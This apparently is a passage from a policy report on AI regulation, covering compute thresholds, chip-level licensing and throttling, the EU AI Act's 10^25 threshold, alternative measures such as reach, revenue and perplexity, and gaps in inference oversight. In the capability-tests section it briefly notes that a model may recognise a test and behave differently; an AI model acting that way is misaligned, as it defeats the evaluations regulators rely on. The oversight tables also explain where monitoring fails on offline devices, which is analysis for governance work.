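The H100 also has counters for floating-point operations, memory traffic and power. Engineers use them to find faults, but Ansari considers them too weak to rely on when the owner is uncooperative. More secure versions would need new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

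An agreement would also have to set a common unit so that regulators could add up reports from different makers. Intel's Loihi 2 counts synaptic operations, and a chip with analogue arrays could count steps but not individual multiplications. Even two ordinary accelerators could report different totals for the same training run if only one counted repeated calculations or 4-bit operations. TPP would be unsuitable because it measures speed, but makers could record operations separately for each number format and let the regulator decide how to weight them.

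#### Built-in limits

One proposed design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each of which disables part of the chip unless the owner regularly obtains a new licence. The blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. In another design, a GPU whose licence has expired slows to 1 percent of its normal speed. Parts of this technology already exist, since Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock. Governments may object more than engineers, because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's computers. Some designs would therefore require approval from several governments.

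In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues propose slowing a chip down instead of switching it off. They simulated an A100 and restricted its L2 cache, the on-chip memory that all its processors share. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by up to 80 percent and hardly affected text generation. Increasing the cache's response time eightfold slowed text generation by 80 percent and hardly affected prompt reading. A chip would therefore need both controls to slow both tasks. The controls would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number on a GPU.

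The results come from simulations of one GPU design and would not apply directly to every accelerator. Groq's LPU has no comparable cache, and its compiler fixes the timing of every step in advance, so an unexpected delay could spoil the calculation. Each maker would have to design its own limits, and an outside body would have to check that these limits slowed different chips by a similar amount.

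#### Devices already in use

Aarne and Petrie suggest starting an agreement with a census of data-centre chips, based on makers' sales records and any government registers. They expect the census to cover nearly all of these chips, because a few large companies own most of them. Owners could then return some chips to have security hardware fitted around them. The rest would be registered and inspected until they wore out.

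They would exempt consumer GPUs. They argue that a recall would be impractical and that the largest companies and governments could not use gaming cards on a large scale without attracting attention. They also think people are unlikely ever to train the most powerful models on large numbers of home computers, which is consistent with the modest size of internet training runs so far.

How well this exemption works depends on the cluster limit. By TPP, 38 RTX 5090s match 16 H100s, so an agreement that monitors clusters from 16 H100s but ignores gaming cards would leave out machines that a small company or a university department can afford. If the limit were 100,000 H100s, matching it would take about 240,000 RTX 5090s, and a purchase of that size would be hard to miss. Phones and microcontrollers matter even less for cluster limits. It would take about 700 phones like the Galaxy S24 Ultra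 to match the TPP of 16 H100s, and their wireless links are far too slow to train a large model together.

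## What could supplement or replace compute thresholds

Phones are hardly relevant to a rule about computing clusters, but they can run models trained on clusters, and most of those models fall below the training compute thresholds. Critics have proposed other ways to choose which models, companies or uses to regulate. Few of these depend on the developer's chips, but several can be applied only after people have started using a model.

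### The case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best first filter now available because regulators can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and a high threshold spares small developers.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, describes how a compute threshold could work as a filter over time. Regulators would set the threshold just above the compute of existing models and require tests of every model above it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If regulators found no dangerous abilities, they would raise the threshold. If they found any, they would base restrictions on the test results rather than the number of operations.

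Without a filter, regulators would have to require these tests for every new model, which Transformer argues would ruin many startups. It also points out that some other measures, such as the number of users, come too late because they are available only after release.

Hardware variety barely weakens this case. The two usual ways of estimating a model's training operations differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference matters to a developer close to a threshold, but it is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

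### The case against

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote one of the main critiques of compute thresholds in 2024, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. Thresholds work well in fields such as aviation, where the measured quantity has a direct and well-tested relationship to harm. In AI, better data, better fine-tuning and new designs can make a model more capable without more training compute, and the danger also depends on how people use the model.

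Falcon 180B, one of Cohere's examples, did worse than Meta's far smaller Llama 3 8B. By the usual formula, Falcon's training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama's about 7.2 × 10^23, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. But both are below the EU's threshold, so the example does not show that the threshold misses the most capable models.

Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with US banking law in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. The law places heavier duties on larger banks, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Chinese developers have a further reason, because export controls limit the chips they can buy. If this argument is right, export controls make compute thresholds less effective.

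More efficient training can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. In September 2026 the startup Magic trained a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the training operations. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the total at about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, around half of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Magic's next model used ten times as much compute and predicted text better than any open base model, but its training run was only about a sixth of the EU's threshold.

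The largest companies are economising too. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the state of the art. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, so they may miss some of the world's most capable models. (McCandlish was describing single training runs. California's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could put some of these models over the line.)

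These objections would apply equally if every developer used the same GPU. Hardware matters here mainly because it changes the price of compute. Ball notes that a fixed threshold covers more companies as chips improve, and gives the example of a single rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with the computing power of a building-sized supercomputer from 2022. The comparison probably mixes number formats, since makers rate supercomputers with 64-bit numbers and AI racks with as few as 4 bits. But even a smaller improvement would let many more developers afford 10^25 operations.

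### The EU dispute over 10^25

The EU's threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

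The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for such models assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the compute threshold might soon no longer match that group of providers.

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the wording of Article 51, which requires the Commission to do this when necessary and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could call for it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so smaller companies can reach 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is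 to spare them.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it had not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

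The threshold is still 10^25. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed it as in force in September 2026, after that summer's amendment to the Act, and there is no sign of a delegated act since.

The Act's threshold is also somewhat flexible. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* (text as of July 27, 2026), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the condition. It can argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment six months later.

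The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far. The same article requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no official list appears to be public yet. These classifications have had consequences since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

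### Seven other measures

The table compares the main alternatives. Some objections in the gaming column come from the sources below, and others follow from how each measure works.

| Measure | What it counts | Does it depend on hardware? | When is it known? | How could a company game it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests | Performance on set tasks | Slightly, through number format and speed | After training | Train for the test, or hide abilities |
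| Reach | People who use the model | Not on the chip, but offline users are hard to count | After release | Split users among several versions |
| Revenue | The company's income | No | After sales begin | Put the model in a separate company |
| Development cost | Money spent on the model | Yes, through chip prices | Roughly, before training | Charge itself low prices for its own chips |
| Architecture | Features of the design or chip | Often | At the design stage | Choose a design just outside the definition |
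| Use | What people do with the system | No | At deployment or later | Misdescribe the purpose |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts a test text | Hardly | During training | Train on similar text |

#### Capability tests

Tests come closest to what regulators care about. For the Commission, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed classifying general-purpose models by their performance in four cognitive domains, according to Ansari. Their framework is one of six studies that informed the Commission's guidelines, as the European Commission's *New JRC collection* (2025) explains. (The JRC is the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.)

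A test with a time limit would partly measure the device the model runs on. By the bandwidth rule, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits generates at most 15 tokens per second on a phone and about 840 on an H100. In ten minutes, the phone could produce 9,000 tokens of reasoning and the H100 about 500,000. A fairer test would limit tokens instead of time and use the same compressed version that customers get.

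A larger problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this awareness to increase in future models. Tests also can't replace an early filter, because they need at least a partly trained model.

#### Reach and revenue

A study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy for the JRC proposes counting a model's reach, the number of people who interact with it directly. Under the plan, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers would report monthly user numbers for their apps and programming interfaces. Providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, and those with millions could face extra oversight.

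The argument for counting users is that a model with ordinary abilities can still do widespread harm if millions of people rely on its biased or false answers. An introductory passage of the EU AI Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, already says that thresholds could take account of the number of users. The Act's criteria for designating individual models also treat 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact.

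A model's reach, meaning how many people use it, can be measured whatever chip it runs on, but the accuracy depends on where it runs. A company that serves a model from its own data centres knows how many accounts use it, while one that publishes the weights sees only downloads. Downloads can understate use, because one download can end up on thousands of machines, or overstate it, because a single server may download the same file every time it restarts. A threshold based on reach would also miss a dangerous model with few users, so it would work better as an addition to a compute threshold than as a replacement.

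Revenue is easier to audit than compute. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that revenue separates startups from large companies better than compute or cost does. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in such startups. They cite US proposals with limits from $5 million in Colorado to $100 billion in Texas, and consider Colorado's far too low.

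Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply with a rule, but not whether its model is dangerous. Under a rule based only on revenue, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world and have no duties. California's SB 53 avoids this by applying to developers that pass its compute threshold and adding duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

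#### Development cost

Casper and colleagues would keep the compute threshold and add a separate one for cost, so that passing either would bring a developer under the rules. A developer can reduce its compute by paying people to write training data, or reduce its costs by having a model generate the data, but it is harder to do both at once. A cost threshold also helps when a developer buys answers from another company's model, since the invoice shows the price even if the compute used is unknown.

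Developers would have to provide an itemised report that an auditor can check, to discourage creative accounting. They could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child-abuse images from training data, if they could show that it did not also make the model more capable. Regulators would update the thresholds as often as every three or six months. The EU has not changed its threshold since 2023.

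A cost threshold would depend on hardware more than any other measure here except some architecture rules. At $2 per hour for an H100, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A company that designs its own chips might do the same work for half that, and so could stay under a $10 million limit with an identical model. Regulators could prevent this by valuing all computing at market rental prices, but chips that their owners never rent out have no such price.

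Appenzeller and Perault also doubt that anyone can say what a distilled model cost. Their example is a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning from DeepSeek's own model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research cost close to $1 billion. Casper and colleagues' exemption for openly available models would remove Meta's share, which narrows the range but leaves open how to allocate much of DeepSeek's research spending.

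#### Rules for particular designs

Another option is to write separate rules for unusual hardware or model designs, as Kashif and colleagues propose for brain-inspired chips. According to Ansari's summary, Watson prefers a weighted score that includes new kinds of hardware alongside other sources of ability, but there is little evidence for choosing the weights.

Rules tied to a kind of chip would also let a developer change its duties by moving the same model from a GPU to a chip with a different label. The NorthPole chip, for example, is classed as brain-inspired but multiplies matrices as a GPU does.

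Rules about the model itself avoid that problem but can become outdated quickly. In 2023 the campaign group PauseAI proposed requiring government approval for models above one billion parameters, a limit that Appenzeller and Perault say would now cover almost any developer with a competitive product. A threshold for a specific subject is easier to defend because it responds to a particular danger. US Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold, and applied it regardless of the chip used.

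#### Duties on use

Much of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. It also lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. Providers of AI systems for these uses will have to meet safety and documentation requirements, which the July 2026 amendment postponed to December 2027 or later.

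The EU AI Act imposes the same duties for a CV-sorting program whether it runs on a server or a laptop, however little compute its model needed. Rules based on use therefore reach small models that training thresholds miss. But an authority usually has to find out about a use before it can act, and the same general-purpose model can write a school essay or a fraudulent email. The Act's duties for users also don't cover personal, non-professional activity, so authorities would have to rely on ordinary criminal law against a private individual.

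Use and ability can also overlap. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating the model as posing systemic risk.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, on average, about a text:

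$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average of the negative logarithms is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

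OpenAI published the logarithm of this number, also called pretraining loss, for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

Pachocki expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then publicly called for limits that require safeguards before each step.

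Perplexity has a clear advantage over operation counts because it does not change if a developer finds a way to train the same model with a fiftieth of the operations. For this reason, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called it "directionally much better than just compute", as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The choice of chip affects perplexity only through small rounding differences, so a regulator would not need to know the chips' utilisation, number formats or location.

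However, developers' losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text and in the same unit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token.

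For example, suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 each and has a perplexity of 4, even though it predicts the word equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would remove this difference.

The common text would also have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. Then either the developer has to let an outsider run its unreleased model, or the outsider has to trust the developer with the text. Security hardware that runs the test without revealing the model or the text might help, but it would bring back some dependence on the chip.

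Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, including everything they learn from reinforcement learning. Developers could easily game it. A limit would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

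The last objection is probably the most serious, because a developer could stop the first stage just short of the limit and use its remaining compute for reinforcement learning. A regulator could combine a perplexity limit with a count of reinforcement-learning operations, but that would bring back the counting problems that perplexity avoids.

### Oversight of inference

All of these measures determine whom to regulate. Ansari looks instead at what governments and companies could do each time a model runs. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms: six monitor use, seven verify what happened and seven restrict what a model or user can do. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial services from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

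That rating means only that the basic technology is in use. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. The ratings also involve some judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

Ansari based the ratings on commercial providers and treats local use as a gap in coverage. The last column below is inferred from what each mechanism needs:

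| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | On a private device without a connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting tokens per request | Deployable now | Stops working, because no provider sees the requests |
| Checking accounts and tracing requests | Deployable now | Stops working |
| Limiting requests per customer | Deployable now | Stops working, and only the device's speed limits use |
| Restricting the countries a service covers | Deployable now | Stops working once someone has the file |
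| Filtering outputs | Deployable now | Works until the owner removes the filter |
| Controlling access to tools | Deployable now | Works if the operating system enforces it |
| Switching a deployment off | Deployable now | Works only if the device later connects for an update |
| Reporting capability tests | Deployable now | Still works, because developers test before release |
| Proving which model ran, with secure hardware | Near-term | Possible if the device has such hardware and the owner cooperates |
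| Proving an output mathematically | Needs research | Possible in principle, but too slow for a phone |

Even on a server, token volume is a weak warning sign. The largest text campaign that Puri simulated needs 12.5 million tokens, only slightly more than a thousand-person company's email filter processes in a day. To spot the campaign, a provider would have to look at what the customer is writing, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

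### One distilled model on a phone

The 8-billion-parameter student model from the section on counting operations, which learned partly from a private teacher model, shows how these options differ. Its total under the Commission's guidelines, 7.4 × 10^23 operations, makes it a general-purpose model but is about a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

Suppose that in one case a large phone maker builds the model into 100 million phones, and in another a startup offers it as a free download:

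| Option | Built in by a large phone maker | Free download from a startup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | Below it | Below it |
| Capability tests | Possible before release | Possible before release, and by anyone afterwards |
| Reach | High, and easy to count | Hard to count |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Perplexity limit for leading models | Almost certainly not reached | Almost certainly not reached |
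| Duties on use | Apply to businesses that use it | Apply to businesses that use it |
| Oversight of inference | Possible through the maker's software | Lost once a user runs the file offline |

Qualifying as a general-purpose model brings only lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. These duties might still apply to a student model with much less training of its own. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as covering smaller variants of any larger model that meets the test.

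Whether a cost limit would cover the student depends on which costs regulators count. At $2 per H100-hour, the student's training cost about $1 million and the teacher's about $17 million. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 percent of a model's development costs come before the final run. If the share were 90 percent here, the full project would have cost around $180 million, and a $100 million limit would cover the student only if regulators counted the teacher and the earlier research.

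Capability tests work in both cases, but they would be slow to run on the phone, where an answer with 64,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 71 minutes. A server can run the same 4-bit weights much faster and give practically the same answers. If testers found a dangerous ability, the phone maker could send out an update, although phones that stayed offline would keep the old version. The startup could delete its download page, but people who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies.

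The Commission could designate the phone maker's model because it has 100 million users. For the startup's version, the strongest early check would be to test its teacher model, which took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. If the startup also sold access to the teacher in the EU, it would have to assess that model for systemic risk. It could then find a dangerous ability in time if it ran the tests before distilling the student.
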